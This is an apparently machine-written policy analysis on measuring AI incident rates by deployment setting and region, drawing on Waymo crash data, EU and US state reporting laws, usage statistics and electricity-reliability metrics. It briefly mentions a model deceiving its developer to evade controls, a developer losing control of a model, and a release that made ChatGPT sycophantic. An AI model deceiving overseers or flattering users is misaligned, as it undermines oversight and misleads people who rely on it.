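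This fits the idea that a shared model behaves similarly wherever it runs, even though San Francisco's human drivers have more than three times the injury rate of Phoenix's. But Waymo chooses its cities and streets, and it may limit service where its cars would struggle. The result may not apply to a city with heavy snow, since none of the five cities gets much.

The city figures show how much Waymo's advantage depends on the human drivers it is compared with. Its reduction is 65% in Los Angeles and 71% in Phoenix against local drivers, but would be 77% and 85% against the combined human rate of 3.77. A transport official in Los Angeles who relied on the overall 82% would expect more injuries prevented per mile than the local figures support.

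The same figures could have led to bad decisions. Early in 2025, an official in Austin could have suspended the service over two crashes. A year and a half later, an investor could have concluded from the 90% reduction in San Francisco that Waymo's software drives especially well there, even though its injury rate is lower in Phoenix and Austin.

A neighbourhood could still have a high crash rate even if its city's average is unremarkable. Waymo publishes its miles and the human crash counts for each map cell, so researchers can look for such neighbourhoods. But with only about 183 injury crashes across five metropolitan areas, most cells would have none, and a cell with two would raise the same question as Austin did.

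## What reporting laws and usage data could supply

Waymo's crash rates by city can be calculated because a federal order requires it to report crashes and it chooses to publish its mileage. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls driving the one area of AI where finding a denominator is largely not a problem. Most other uses of AI lack both a denominator and a reliable count of harm. New laws in the European Union and three US states will require some AI companies to report incidents, and several large developers publish figures on who uses AI and for what. Together, these reports and figures could supply rates for more settings, but the laws leave out most of the harms described so far, and the usage figures rarely cover the same people as the incidents.

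### Who must report, and what counts

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. A provider is roughly the company that sells a system under its own name, and high-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

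The American laws have a different target. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

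- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe

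| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Field for place | Country | None | None | None |
| Field for setting | Intended purpose | Only whether the developer was using the model internally | Same as California | Same as California |
| Required yearly summary | None in Article 73 | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

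The EU's fields come from a draft form, and the Illinois deadline and summary date come from the bill as one chamber passed it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law still requires the same four items as California's: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The EU shortens its deadline to ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. All three states require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

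A wrongful arrest, a missed case of sepsis or a teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot would not normally have to be reported in any of the three states. Even the romance scam with more than 20,000 victims would not qualify as a catastrophic risk unless it did over $1 billion in damage and the model had acted without meaningful human supervision. That scope is reasonable for laws about catastrophes, but it means that a low number of reports would not show that AI did little harm that year.

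The state totals also don't show where incidents happened. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and it doesn't limit reports to harm that happens there. If thieves stole the weights of a widely used model and someone died as a result, the developer might have to report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois. Adding the three states' totals would then count it three times.

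### What a yearly summary would hide

California's Office of Emergency Services must begin producing summaries in January 2027. The law requires only "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It sends the summaries to the legislature and the governor. The law doesn't explicitly require publication, though a report to a legislature is likely to become public.

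If the office's summary gave only a total of four incidents, a reader couldn't tell whether all four involved one company's model or four companies had one each. In the first case, the obvious response would be to investigate that company, while the second might point to a weakness that the whole industry shares.

It would be hard to publish more detail and keep developers anonymous. Only a few companies train models this large, so a table that listed one incident at a hospital in Fresno could easily identify the developer. Outsiders couldn't get that detail from the original reports either, because all three states exempt those reports from their public records laws.

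New York has the most freedom to improve its summary. The law's rulemaking section lets the administering office consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, so the office could probably add fields for place and deployment setting without a new statute. The final version of the law dates from March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same starting date for Illinois's law.

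### Europe's delay and its rules on location

Santoro wrote in April 2026 that the EU's reporting rules would take effect that August. In July, the EU postponed many duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit scoring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

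The amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 73 itself, which seems to have little to apply to until those rules take effect. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, lists the reporting duty as in force since August 2026 for some of the regulated products.

Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. A hiring tool already on the market before December 2027 is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Reports could therefore rise for several years simply because the law covers more systems.

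The law's focus on the country where harm occurred is promising, but some incidents could still be recorded under the wrong country. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a provider that doesn't know the exact location uses the deployer's business address. If a recruitment agency in Dublin used a faulty tool to reject applicants in Spain and Poland, and the provider didn't know where the applicants lived, the incident would count as Irish.

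The second rule applies when the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. With some exceptions, such as systems for critical infrastructure, that company reports to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office then passes the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The reports that national authorities receive could therefore be concentrated in whichever country hosts the most AI companies' European offices.

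A more precise map would be difficult anyway, because the European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has no field for where in a country the harm occurred. It has fields for the addresses of the provider and of the person who first reported the incident, but neither address has to be near the harm.

The form is more useful for the other breakdowns. It has a field for the software version, which would help trace a bad update. It also has a field for the system's registration number in an EU database. Much of that database will be public, so an analyst could use the number to sort incidents by type of use. A field for the estimated number of users affected would help distinguish large incidents from small ones, but the form has no field for how many people used the system without harm.

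The EU's definition of a serious incident could also skew comparisons between settings. Under the draft guidance, interference with fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and on a large scale. One of the guidance's examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds, so a single wrongful arrest might not qualify on those grounds.

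For AI medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of rights infringements, because separate device laws already cover deaths and injuries. Counting only these reports could therefore make hospitals look much safer than they are.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office if the EU considers their models a systemic risk. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025. The reports could include some chatbot incidents that the high-risk rules miss. For high-risk systems, national authorities must pass reports to the Commission, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish them.

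### Shared fields and medical device reports

Records from different countries would be easier to combine if they used the same fields. The OECD proposed 29 fields in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), including the country and the industry involved. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says that the EU seeks to align with this framework. The OECD's fields would let researchers break down incidents by country and broad setting, which the American state forms don't allow. But the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't measure how much people used the system.

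US medical device reports already have some of what the AI laws lack. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, and about some malfunctions. Hospitals must also report deaths. The hospital's part of the form records the type of location, such as a hospital, a nursing home or the patient's home, which is close to a deployment setting. The FDA publishes individual reports in a searchable database, with some details removed.

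These reports still can't give a rate, and the FDA warns against using them for that purpose. Many events go unreported, and the database doesn't record how often doctors used each device. Clinical software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device falls outside this reporting duty.

### What developers publish about use

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed usage figures by place. Its September 2025 Economic Index report compared each country's estimated share of the use of its chatbot, Claude, with the country's share of the world's working-age population. The United States had 21.6% of use and India had 7.2%. Anthropic also reported what people used Claude for in countries with enough conversations in its sample.

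It didn't publish the total number of conversations, so these figures can't give incidents per million uses. But shares are enough to look for a concentration, as they were for South Carolina's outages:

(country's share of incidents) ÷ (country's share of use)

As a rough illustration, we can combine Claude's figures with the AIAAIC Repository's entries from May 2024, of which 46.9% were American and 2.3% Indian.

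United States: 46.9 ÷ 21.6 = 2.2

India: 2.3 ÷ 7.2 = 0.3

The United States had about 86 times as many entries per person as India, but only about seven times as many relative to this measure of use. Heavier use could therefore explain much of the gap, and unequal reporting could easily produce the remaining sevenfold difference. The calculation is crude because Claude's users may not be typical of all AI users, and many of the repository's entries don't involve chatbots. A proper ratio would need counts of Claude's own incidents by country, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

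OpenAI's figures are better for types of use. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, report that people were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. They classified a sample and found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. That suggests a weekly exposure of:

18 billion × 0.019 ≈ 340 million messages

A study of emotional harm would need this kind of denominator, but the sample excludes users who said they were under 18, the group at the centre of many of the best-known chatbot lawsuits. The categories also describe only topics, so they don't separate a passing question about a friend from a message by someone in crisis. OpenAI's separate estimate of conversations that show signs of suicidal planning comes closer, but it isn't broken down by country or age.

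Microsoft estimated that 28.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 64% in the United Arab Emirates. The estimates cover products from many companies, which is an advantage over the other two sources. But someone who tries a chatbot once counts the same as someone who talks to one for hours a day. If heavy users face more risk, two countries with equal shares of users could have very different exposure.

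The state laws add little here. They require frontier developers to publish the supported languages and intended uses of each new model, but a company can comply by listing Icelandic and medical advice without saying whether they account for a tenth of its traffic or almost none.

### Three denominators for the same harm

People measuring AI activity in healthcare also have to decide what to count, and Santoro describes three options. The broadest is every output a model produces, such as a risk score, whether or not a doctor sees it. A narrower one is the AI-assisted decision, where a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The third is the patient encounter, meaning a visit or stay during which an AI system was active in any way.

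The choice can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, two hospitals use the same system, and the harms are the same in every row.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 12 | 24 | B |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 40,000 | |
| AI-assisted decisions | 30,000 | 60,000 | |
| Model outputs | 900,000 | 400,000 | |
| Harms per 10,000 encounters | 12 | 6 | A, by a factor of 2 |
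| Harms per 10,000 decisions | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Harms per million outputs | 13 | 60 | B, by a factor of 4.5 |

Hospital A's patients are sicker and stay longer, so the system scores each of them 90 times, compared with ten times at Hospital B. Hospital A therefore has fewer harms per score, even though each patient there is twice as likely to be harmed. The effect was milder for the sepsis tool, where the gap in false alarms between Michigan and MetroHealth almost disappeared when measured per score.

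The rate per encounter is the most useful to a patient choosing a hospital, because it is closest to the risk the patient faces. A hospital checking how its doctors work with the system would learn more from the rate per decision. The rate per output might help the software's maker, but running the model more often can lower it without helping anyone.

Encounters are the easiest unit to count, and hospitals can already estimate them, but the total includes visits where the AI hardly mattered. Most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix this. Tracing a patient's injury to one particular output would require much more documentation than current systems support.

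Even a perfect count of decisions wouldn't show that AI caused the harm. If 4 in 10,000 AI-assisted decisions lead to harm, the rate for similar decisions without AI could be 2 or 8 in 10,000. Santoro makes this point, which is why robotaxi studies need human drivers for comparison. He also wants healthcare rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

### Where a rate is possible

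The table groups the main settings by what a breakdown would still need. "One added duty" means a single new reporting requirement, based on records someone already has or could reasonably keep.

| Setting | Prospect | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's robotaxis | Possible now | Nothing at city level |
| Other robotaxis | One added duty | Miles driven in each city |
| Hospital AI | One added duty | A mark in health records for AI-assisted decisions |
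| Police facial recognition | One added duty | Searches, the arrests that follow and how many prove wrong |
| Hiring software | One added duty | Applications screened and recommended, by position and group |
| General chatbots and companion apps | One added duty, for bad responses | Relevant conversations and bad responses, by country and age group |
| Injuries linked to chatbots | Not in sight | A reliable count of injuries |
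| Deepfakes and AI-assisted scams | Not in sight | An agreed unit of exposure and most of the victims |
| Catastrophic incidents | Not in sight | Enough incidents to estimate a rate |

A usable rate for hiring may be closer than it looks. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but notes that nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes. But vendors may hold much of this information, as pymetrics did for the applications that Bommasani and colleagues analysed. If a law made vendors report such data, it could be used to find positions with unusually low selection rates for a group, though deciding whether those rates were unlawful would take more investigation.

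The police entry is more promising. Detroit already counts its searches, and its settlement required an audit of the arrests that followed, so at least some of the necessary records must exist. But unless police also tell people when software helped identify them, departments may look better by disclosing less.

A company that runs a chatbot can count conversations and test a random sample of the chatbot's responses. This would fix the main weakness in OpenAI's published failure rates, which come from deliberately difficult conversations. The company usually won't know what happened to the user afterwards, so it could measure the rate of bad responses but not of injuries. Companies that run companion apps could do the same, but a small one might have too few relevant conversations to break the rate down by country.

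Europe could collect the missing exposure data for high-risk systems. The AI Act requires their providers to monitor how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, using data from deployers where relevant. The Commission must issue guidance and a template for these monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the postponed duties begin. If the template included the number of uses by country and setting, regulators would have a denominator for the incident reports. But the monitoring duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data from police, so facial recognition would probably need a separate rule.

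Rates are much harder to calculate for deepfakes because no single company sees them all. People can run image and voice generators on their own computers, where no company counts the outputs. Santoro lists several possible denominators, including the number of fake files people make and the number of people who see them. A platform could report how many deepfakes it removed per million posts, but that rate would rise when the platform got better at detecting them, and it would not include cloned voices on private phone calls.

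## What a report by setting and region would contain

Electricity regulators ask utilities for more than averages, because a utility can have a good SAIFI (the average number of interruptions per customer) even if one road loses power every month. The reports also count the customers with the worst service, list the worst circuits and compare rural lines with other rural lines. Most of these measures could be adapted for AI wherever someone can count both incidents and use. Some have faults that an AI report should avoid, such as thresholds that reward fixing the easiest cases and rankings that mostly identify large places.

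### Customers with the worst service

CEMI, short for Customers Experiencing Multiple Interruptions, is the share of customers who had at least a set number of sustained interruptions in a year. CEMI-4 usually means four or more. CELID, or Customers Experiencing Long Interruption Durations, is the share who were without power for at least a set time, such as eight hours. *Customer-Focused Reliability Metrics* (Small, 2026) counts about fifteen US jurisdictions that have adopted requirements to report measures like these.

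An AI version of CEMI could give the share of job applicants whom one vendor's software rejected at four or more employers. An AI version of CELID could give the share of wrongly banned users who were still locked out after a week.

The names of these indices don't show exactly what they count. JEA, the public utility in Jacksonville, Florida, uses CEMI-5 for customers with six or more outages. Electricity Canada's *CTAIDI and CELIDt Reporting* warns that the time in CELID sometimes refers to one outage and sometimes to the whole year. A customer with three five-hour outages counts towards CELID-12 if the utility adds up the hours, but not if it judges each outage separately.

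A single threshold can also hide progress. As Small points out, cutting a customer's outages from ten to five leaves CEMI-4 unchanged, while cutting them from four to three improves it, so a company with a CEMI-4 target could do well by neglecting its worst-served customers. Reporting the whole distribution avoids this problem. The Michigan Administrative Code requires every level from CEMI-0 to CEMI-10+, and CELID at 8, 24 and 48 hours. In its *RIIO-ED2 Regulatory Instructions and Guidance* (2025), Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, asks how many customers had each number of higher-voltage interruptions from zero to ten, how many had more than ten, and the highest number any customer had.

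CEMI would raise a privacy problem for AI because it requires tracking each person for a year. Utilities do this by linking outages to customer accounts. A chatbot company that did the same for conversations about self-harm would create a very sensitive file. It could instead keep a running count of bad responses for each account, without the text, and publish only the distribution of those counts. People who use several accounts would look like several people with fewer bad responses each, so the published share of people with repeated bad responses would probably be too low.

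### Lists of the worst circuits

A circuit, or feeder, is a line that carries power from a substation to a group of customers. Michigan requires utilities with at least a million customers to list their ten worst circuits, and smaller utilities to list their worst 1%. A rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature (2000) requires utilities to rank every circuit separately by SAIFI, SAIDI and CAIDI.

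A list fixed at ten entries is full even after a year when the whole network did well. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission (2024) uses a threshold instead, so its list can be empty. A feeder is listed if its SAIDI or SAIFI exceeds the system's figure by at least 300%, making it at least four times as high. The utility must give a reason for each listed feeder, highlight any that were over the threshold two years running, and leave out feeders with fewer than ten customers.

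The AI equivalent would be a list of settings within regions, such as companion apps in one state. If the list were ranked by raw rate, the smallest entries would dominate the top, as Austin did after Waymo's first two crashes there. Requiring a minimum number of users wouldn't prevent this if incidents are rare, so the list would need to require a minimum number of expected incidents.

A circuit with a good average can still include a few customers with very poor service, so Britain identifies its "worst-served customers" individually, and companies can draw on a special allowance to improve their supply. Under Ofgem's *ED3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2026), a customer currently qualifies after 12 unplanned interruptions in three years, with at least two in each year. From April 2028, the yearly minimum falls to one. Someone with seven, four and one interruptions in successive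 years doesn't qualify now but would under the new rule. Only faults on higher-voltage lines count, so a household whose street cable keeps failing may never qualify.

Australia uses a similar three-year window. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Distribution Reliability Measures Guideline* (2024) covers customers whose unplanned time without power is more than four times the network average. Networks must name the five feeders with the most such customers and report how many each has.

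Three years of data would help measure rare AI harms, but a chatbot's underlying model may change several times over those years. A three-year rate could then describe software that nobody uses any more. The report could publish the three-year rate beside the latest year's and mark when each new version arrived.

### Comparing like with like

Long rural lines have more outages than city cables even when the company looks after both properly. AEMC's *Distribution Reliability Measures*, from the Australian Energy Market Commission, explains that sorting feeders into classes makes comparisons between networks more realistic. The regulator's guideline has four main classes:

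- CBD feeders mostly serve high-rise offices in a state or territory capital, through underground cables
- urban feeders carry a peak load of more than 0.3 megavolt-amperes per kilometre
- short rural feeders are less than 200 kilometres long
- long rural feeders are all the rest

The 2026–27 targets for two networks in the state of Victoria, in minutes of unplanned outages per customer, show how much the classes differ.

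| Network | Urban | Short rural | Long rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powercor's *Network reliability* | 57 | 104 | 241 |
| AusNet | 81 | 193 | 310 |

An average of 200 minutes would be poor on either network's urban feeders and good on its long rural ones. An AI report would use deployment setting in place of feeder class, so it would compare companion apps in one region with companion apps elsewhere.

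Companies could reclassify their products to look better in such a report. Suppose a company's health advice has 2.0 incidents per million conversations and its general chat has 0.2. If the company moves ten million borderline conversations, with five incidents among them, from general chat to health advice, both rates fall even though the total number of incidents stays the same.

| Incidents per million conversations | Health advice | General chat | Both |
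|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 ÷ 10 = 2.0 | 18 ÷ 90 = 0.20 | 38 ÷ 100 = 0.38 |
| After | 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 | 13 ÷ 80 = 0.16 | 38 ÷ 100 = 0.38 |

Both rates fall, even though the conversations themselves haven't changed. The borderline conversations were riskier than the average general chat but safer than the average health query, so moving them lowered both rates.

Electricity regulators have some protection against this. Australia separates urban and rural feeders by load and length, which outsiders can check. In Britain, a circuit should keep the same identifier from year to year where possible, and companies must agree any new definition of a circuit with Ofgem in advance. The figures for individual circuits must also reconcile with the total. An AI regulator could also require companies to recalculate last year's figures whenever they change a category. In this example, the figures would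 then be 1.25 and 0.16 in both years, showing no improvement.

### With and without major events

The nearest AI equivalent of a hurricane is a faulty release that causes many incidents at once, like the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. A report should give each rate with and without such events, because a company with one very bad week a year needs better checks before launch, while a company with steady incidents throughout the year needs a better product.

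Puerto Rico shows why both figures matter. The average customer there had 19 interruptions in 2024, and 14 of them had nothing to do with hurricanes or other major events, according to EIA. The mainland average was 1.3 in 2023, even with major events included. EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026) reports that outage time from these routine interruptions rose by another 19% in 2025.

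The IEEE's statistical rule for major events wouldn't work well for AI incidents, because it needs a meaningful figure for most days and many AI settings would have no incidents on most days. A simpler rule could count incidents that investigators trace to one faulty release as a single major event. The regulator would have to write the rule before the year began, or a company could exclude its worst week afterward. Utilities have also used different definitions. According to the State of Oregon's *Oregon IOUs Seven Year Electrical Service Reliability Study 2018 2025*, two of the state's three big utilities defined major events differently before 2012, and the other didn't report them separately.

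The report should still account for the events it excludes. British electricity companies must state how many days, incidents, interrupted customers and lost minutes they have removed, so that the remaining figures plus the exclusions equal the total.

Even a good rule for excluding rare events may need changing if those events become common. British companies can currently exclude a storm from the figures that determine their rewards and penalties once it causes eight times the usual daily number of higher-voltage faults. Ofgem is considering raising the threshold to 13 times, because storms that were once rare may be becoming normal. Similarly, if faulty AI releases happened every month, figures that excluded them would omit much of the risk users face.

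### Places that rank high every year

One bad year may be bad luck, so a report needs some way to tell a lasting hot spot from a temporary one. Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026), in *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, developed a measure for this using outage records from 2,984 US counties. They multiplied the duration of each outage by the largest number of customers affected, and combined the results into a score for each county and year. A county in the top 10% was a hot spot for that year. Then, for 2015 to 2023:

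persistence index = years as a hot spot ÷ 9

Thirty-six counties were hot spots every year, which gave them the index's maximum value of 1. Ganbold and colleagues then ranked each county against others in its own state and found 16 that were persistent on both rankings, which they treat as high-confidence hot spots.

If the top 10% were a random draw each year, a county's chance of appearing nine times in a row would be one in a billion, so luck can't explain 36 such counties. But population could explain many of them, because the score rises with the number of customers affected. Ranking counties within states doesn't remove this effect, since a state's most populous county will still tend to rank near the top.

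The regional results also suggest that a report should show severity separately from the index. Of the 21 regions in the study, a group of three counties in Arizona and the desert Southwest had the highest average index. Yet the average Arizona customer was without power for less than two hours in 2024, according to EIA. Iowa had the lowest average index but the highest average severity, perhaps because of the 2020 derecho. The index is designed not to reflect a single disaster like that.

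An AI version should rank places by incidents per use, or the United States would top the list every year because so many people use AI there. The double ranking then becomes useful. If an unusually diligent press raised the recorded rates for all AI settings in a region, the region's companion apps would rank high nationally but wouldn't stand out from other settings there. If companion apps ranked high on both lists, good local reporting would be a less likely explanation, though still a possible one, because journalists might cover companion apps especially closely.

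### What each record needs

A report like this depends on consistent records. The OECD's proposed framework and the EU's draft form already include some of these fields.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Location | Separate entries for the victim, user, deployer and developer |
| Setting | One choice from a fixed list, such as hospital triage |
| Model version | The model and release, its standing instructions and its tools |
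| Language | The language in which the person used the system |
| Affected group | Age band, and other characteristics that matter in that setting |
| Severity | The number of people harmed, and the worst harm to any of them |
| Exposure unit | What counts as one use, and how many uses there were |
| Estimated capture rate | The share of incidents that the record contains, with a range and a method |

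Exposure and capture rate describe a whole stratum, while the other fields describe a single incident. Companies would also have to count use in the same categories.

The version field should record more than the model's name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a change to the chatbot Grok's standing instructions in May 2025 led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The paper also lists faults in an AI agent's tools and in the code that connects the agent to them.

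Often nobody will know exactly how many people an AI incident affected. Australian electricity networks have the same problem when one of the three wires in a high-voltage line fails, and the regulator tells them to assume that 67% of the customers downstream lost power. The assumption is crude, but every company uses the same one. An AI regulator could set similar defaults, such as what share of a faulty release's users a company should count as affected when it has no better estimate.

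Capture rate is the hardest field to fill. British companies must report interruptions with at least 97% accuracy at the highest voltages, 95% on high-voltage lines and 90% on low-voltage ones, and auditors check samples. Auditors could check chatbot responses in much the same way if bad ones are common. If one response in 100 is bad, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 bad ones. But if an injury follows one conversation in a million, a random sample of 10,000 conversations will almost certainly include none that preceded an injury.

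For rare injuries, auditors could start with cases from another source, such as court or hospital files, and check how many appear in the record. If 30 of 50 do, the estimated capture rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 74%. Court cases are more likely than others to reach the news, so an estimate based on them would probably be too high for a record compiled from news reports.

All this reporting costs money, and regulators sometimes decide not to require more. Ofgem decided against additional reporting streams for worst-served customers because the burden would be disproportionate. AI companies could use software to count uses by version, language and approximate location. The fields that need human judgment, such as severity, apply only to incidents, which are far fewer than uses. However, a company that doesn't know its users' ages would have to estimate how much teenagers use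 its product.

A regulator could also introduce the report gradually. Small recommends that utilities track CEMI and CELID before anyone sets targets for them. In 2014 the Massachusetts regulator decided that the two measures should be for reporting only, and a decade later utilities and regulators agreed that companies should formally report them every year.

Some of the most useful evidence doesn't belong in a public report. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep activity logs, including an agent's written reasoning, and give them to investigators on request. Public databases usually lack this material because it can be sensitive.

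### How finely the data can be cut

Every extra field lets an analyst divide the incidents into more cells, with fewer incidents in each. A reasonable minimum for a cell is the number of incidents needed to notice that its rate has doubled.

Suppose a cell would have *m* incidents in an ordinary year. If incidents occur independently, the actual count will vary around *m* by chance. The square root of the count is easier to work with because its standard deviation is about ½ whatever *m* is.

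We want a false alarm in at most 5% of ordinary years. That puts the alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the ordinary level:

threshold = √m + 1.645 × ½

We also want an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate has doubled. The doubled level, √(2m), must then be 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold:

√(2m) = √m + (1.645 + 0.842) × ½

(√2 − 1) × √m = 1.24

√m = 3.0, so m = 9

A cell therefore needs about nine expected incidents to detect a doubled rate. The approximation works well here, because an exact calculation with nine expected incidents sets the alarm at 15 or more, which gives a false alarm in 4% of ordinary years and catches a doubled rate 79% of the time. Detecting a 50% increase takes about 31 expected incidents, and detecting a tripled rate takes three.

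These are recorded incidents. If the record captures a tenth of what happens, nine recorded incidents correspond to about 90 real ones.

At its pace in the summer of 2026, the AI Incident Database would take about two years to add 1,200 entries. Ten settings and 20 regions make 200 cells, so 1,200 incidents would give an average of six per cell. In a cell where six incidents are expected, the chance of noticing a doubled rate is about 65%. Splitting the cells further by five languages would make 1,000 cells with an average of 1.2 incidents each, and the report would be mostly noise. Incidents also cluster in a few settings, so many of the 200 cells would have fewer than six.

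False hot spots are a problem even with enough data. If 200 cells each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten will look dangerous in a year when none is. Requiring an alarm two years running, as New Mexico does for the feeders it highlights, cuts the expected number of false alarms to 0.5 (200 × 0.05 × 0.05). But in a cell with nine expected incidents a year, it also cuts the chance of catching a lasting doubling of the rate from 80% to 64%, and delays the warning by a year.

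Another option is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 200 cells to about 5%, each cell would need around 27 expected incidents, which for most AI harms would mean much larger regions. Neither approach protects against biased reporting, because a local newspaper that covers every chatbot failure will raise the count year after year.

### A specimen report

The figures below are invented. They cover one year, two settings and four regions, and rates are per million conversations. "Expected" is the number of incidents a region would have in a setting at that setting's average rate.

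| Setting and region | Conversations (millions) | Incidents | Expected | Rate | 95% interval | Pooled estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion apps, North | 80 | 36 | 48 | 0.45 | 0.32 to 0.62 | 0.47 | No flag |
| Companion apps, East | 53 | 24 | 31.8 | 0.45 | 0.29 to 0.67 | 0.48 | No flag |
| Companion apps, South | 15 | 27 | 9 | 1.80 | 1.19 to 2.62 | 1.32 | Flag |
| Companion apps, West | 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.50 | 0.31 to 4.38 | 0.75 | Too few to judge |
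| All companion apps | 150 | 90 | | 0.60 | | | |
| Study help, North | 240 | 23 | 24 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.10 | No flag |
| Study help, East | 150 | 15 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.16 | 0.10 | No flag |
| Study help, South | 50 | 6 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.11 | Too few to judge |
| Study help, West | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 | 0.10 | Too few to judge |
| All study help | 450 | 45 | | 0.10 | | | |

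The overall rate for all 600 million conversations is 0.225, and readers who saw only that figure would not know there was a problem in the South. A breakdown by region alone would show the South's rate of 0.51 but not which product caused it.

A cell gets a flag if it meets four conditions. It must have at least nine expected incidents, an interval entirely above the setting's average and a pooled estimate at least twice that average. It must also have met the same conditions the year before, which we can assume the South's companion apps did. Their calculation for this year is:

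Expected incidents: 15 × 0.60 = 9

Rate: 27 ÷ 15 = 1.80

Weight on the cell's own rate: 15 ÷ (15 + 10) = 0.6

Pooled estimate: 0.6 × 1.80 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 1.32

The 10 in the weight means that a region's own record counts for half of its estimate at 10 million conversations. For study help, where incidents are rarer, the halfway point is 60 million. The South's pooled estimate of 1.32 is 2.2 times the companion-app average, so it passes. The South has 10% of companion-app use and 30% of the incidents, which makes it a concentration.

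The West's raw rate of 1.50 is almost as high, but it comes from three incidents where 1.2 would be normal. The interval runs from half to seven times the average. "Too few to judge" is the right label because readers could take "no flag" to mean that the West has no problem.

Next, the regulator should check whether one event explains the result. Suppose a faulty release caused seven of the South's 27 incidents and 13 of the 63 elsewhere. Without those incidents, the rates are 1.33 in the South and 0.37 in the other regions combined. The ratio between them falls only from 3.9 to 3.6, so the release wasn't the main cause of the difference.

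Better reporting in the South could also explain part of the gap. Suppose an audit finds 30 of 50 known cases in the record for the South, and 25 of 50 for the other regions. The 95% intervals for the capture rates are then 45% to 74% in the South and 36% to 64% elsewhere. Even if the true capture rates were 74% and 36%, the South would capture only about twice as large a share of its incidents, and its true incident rate would still be about 1.9 times that of the other regions. The flag is still fairly well supported, though the South's incident rate may be closer to that of the other regions than it first appeared.

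The table can't show whether the 27 incidents happened to 27 people or to five. A figure like CEMI would show this. A regulator might then compare users in the South with users of the same age and language elsewhere, and ask the companies to explain any difference, as New Mexico asks its utilities to do.

If the table is published, neighbours might recognize a victim from the West, which had only three incidents. Leaving that cell blank wouldn't help, because anyone could subtract the other three regions from the total of 90. Combining the West with the East would give 27 incidents in 55 million conversations, or 0.49 per million. That would protect the victims but hide a real problem in the West, so the regulator should keep the separate figures and check them privately as they grow.

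If only one companion app operates in the South, the flag also identifies the company, but that is a much weaker reason for secrecy than protecting a teenager's identity. Most people can't choose which network delivers their electricity, so an outage report for their area also identifies the company, and regulators publish it anyway.

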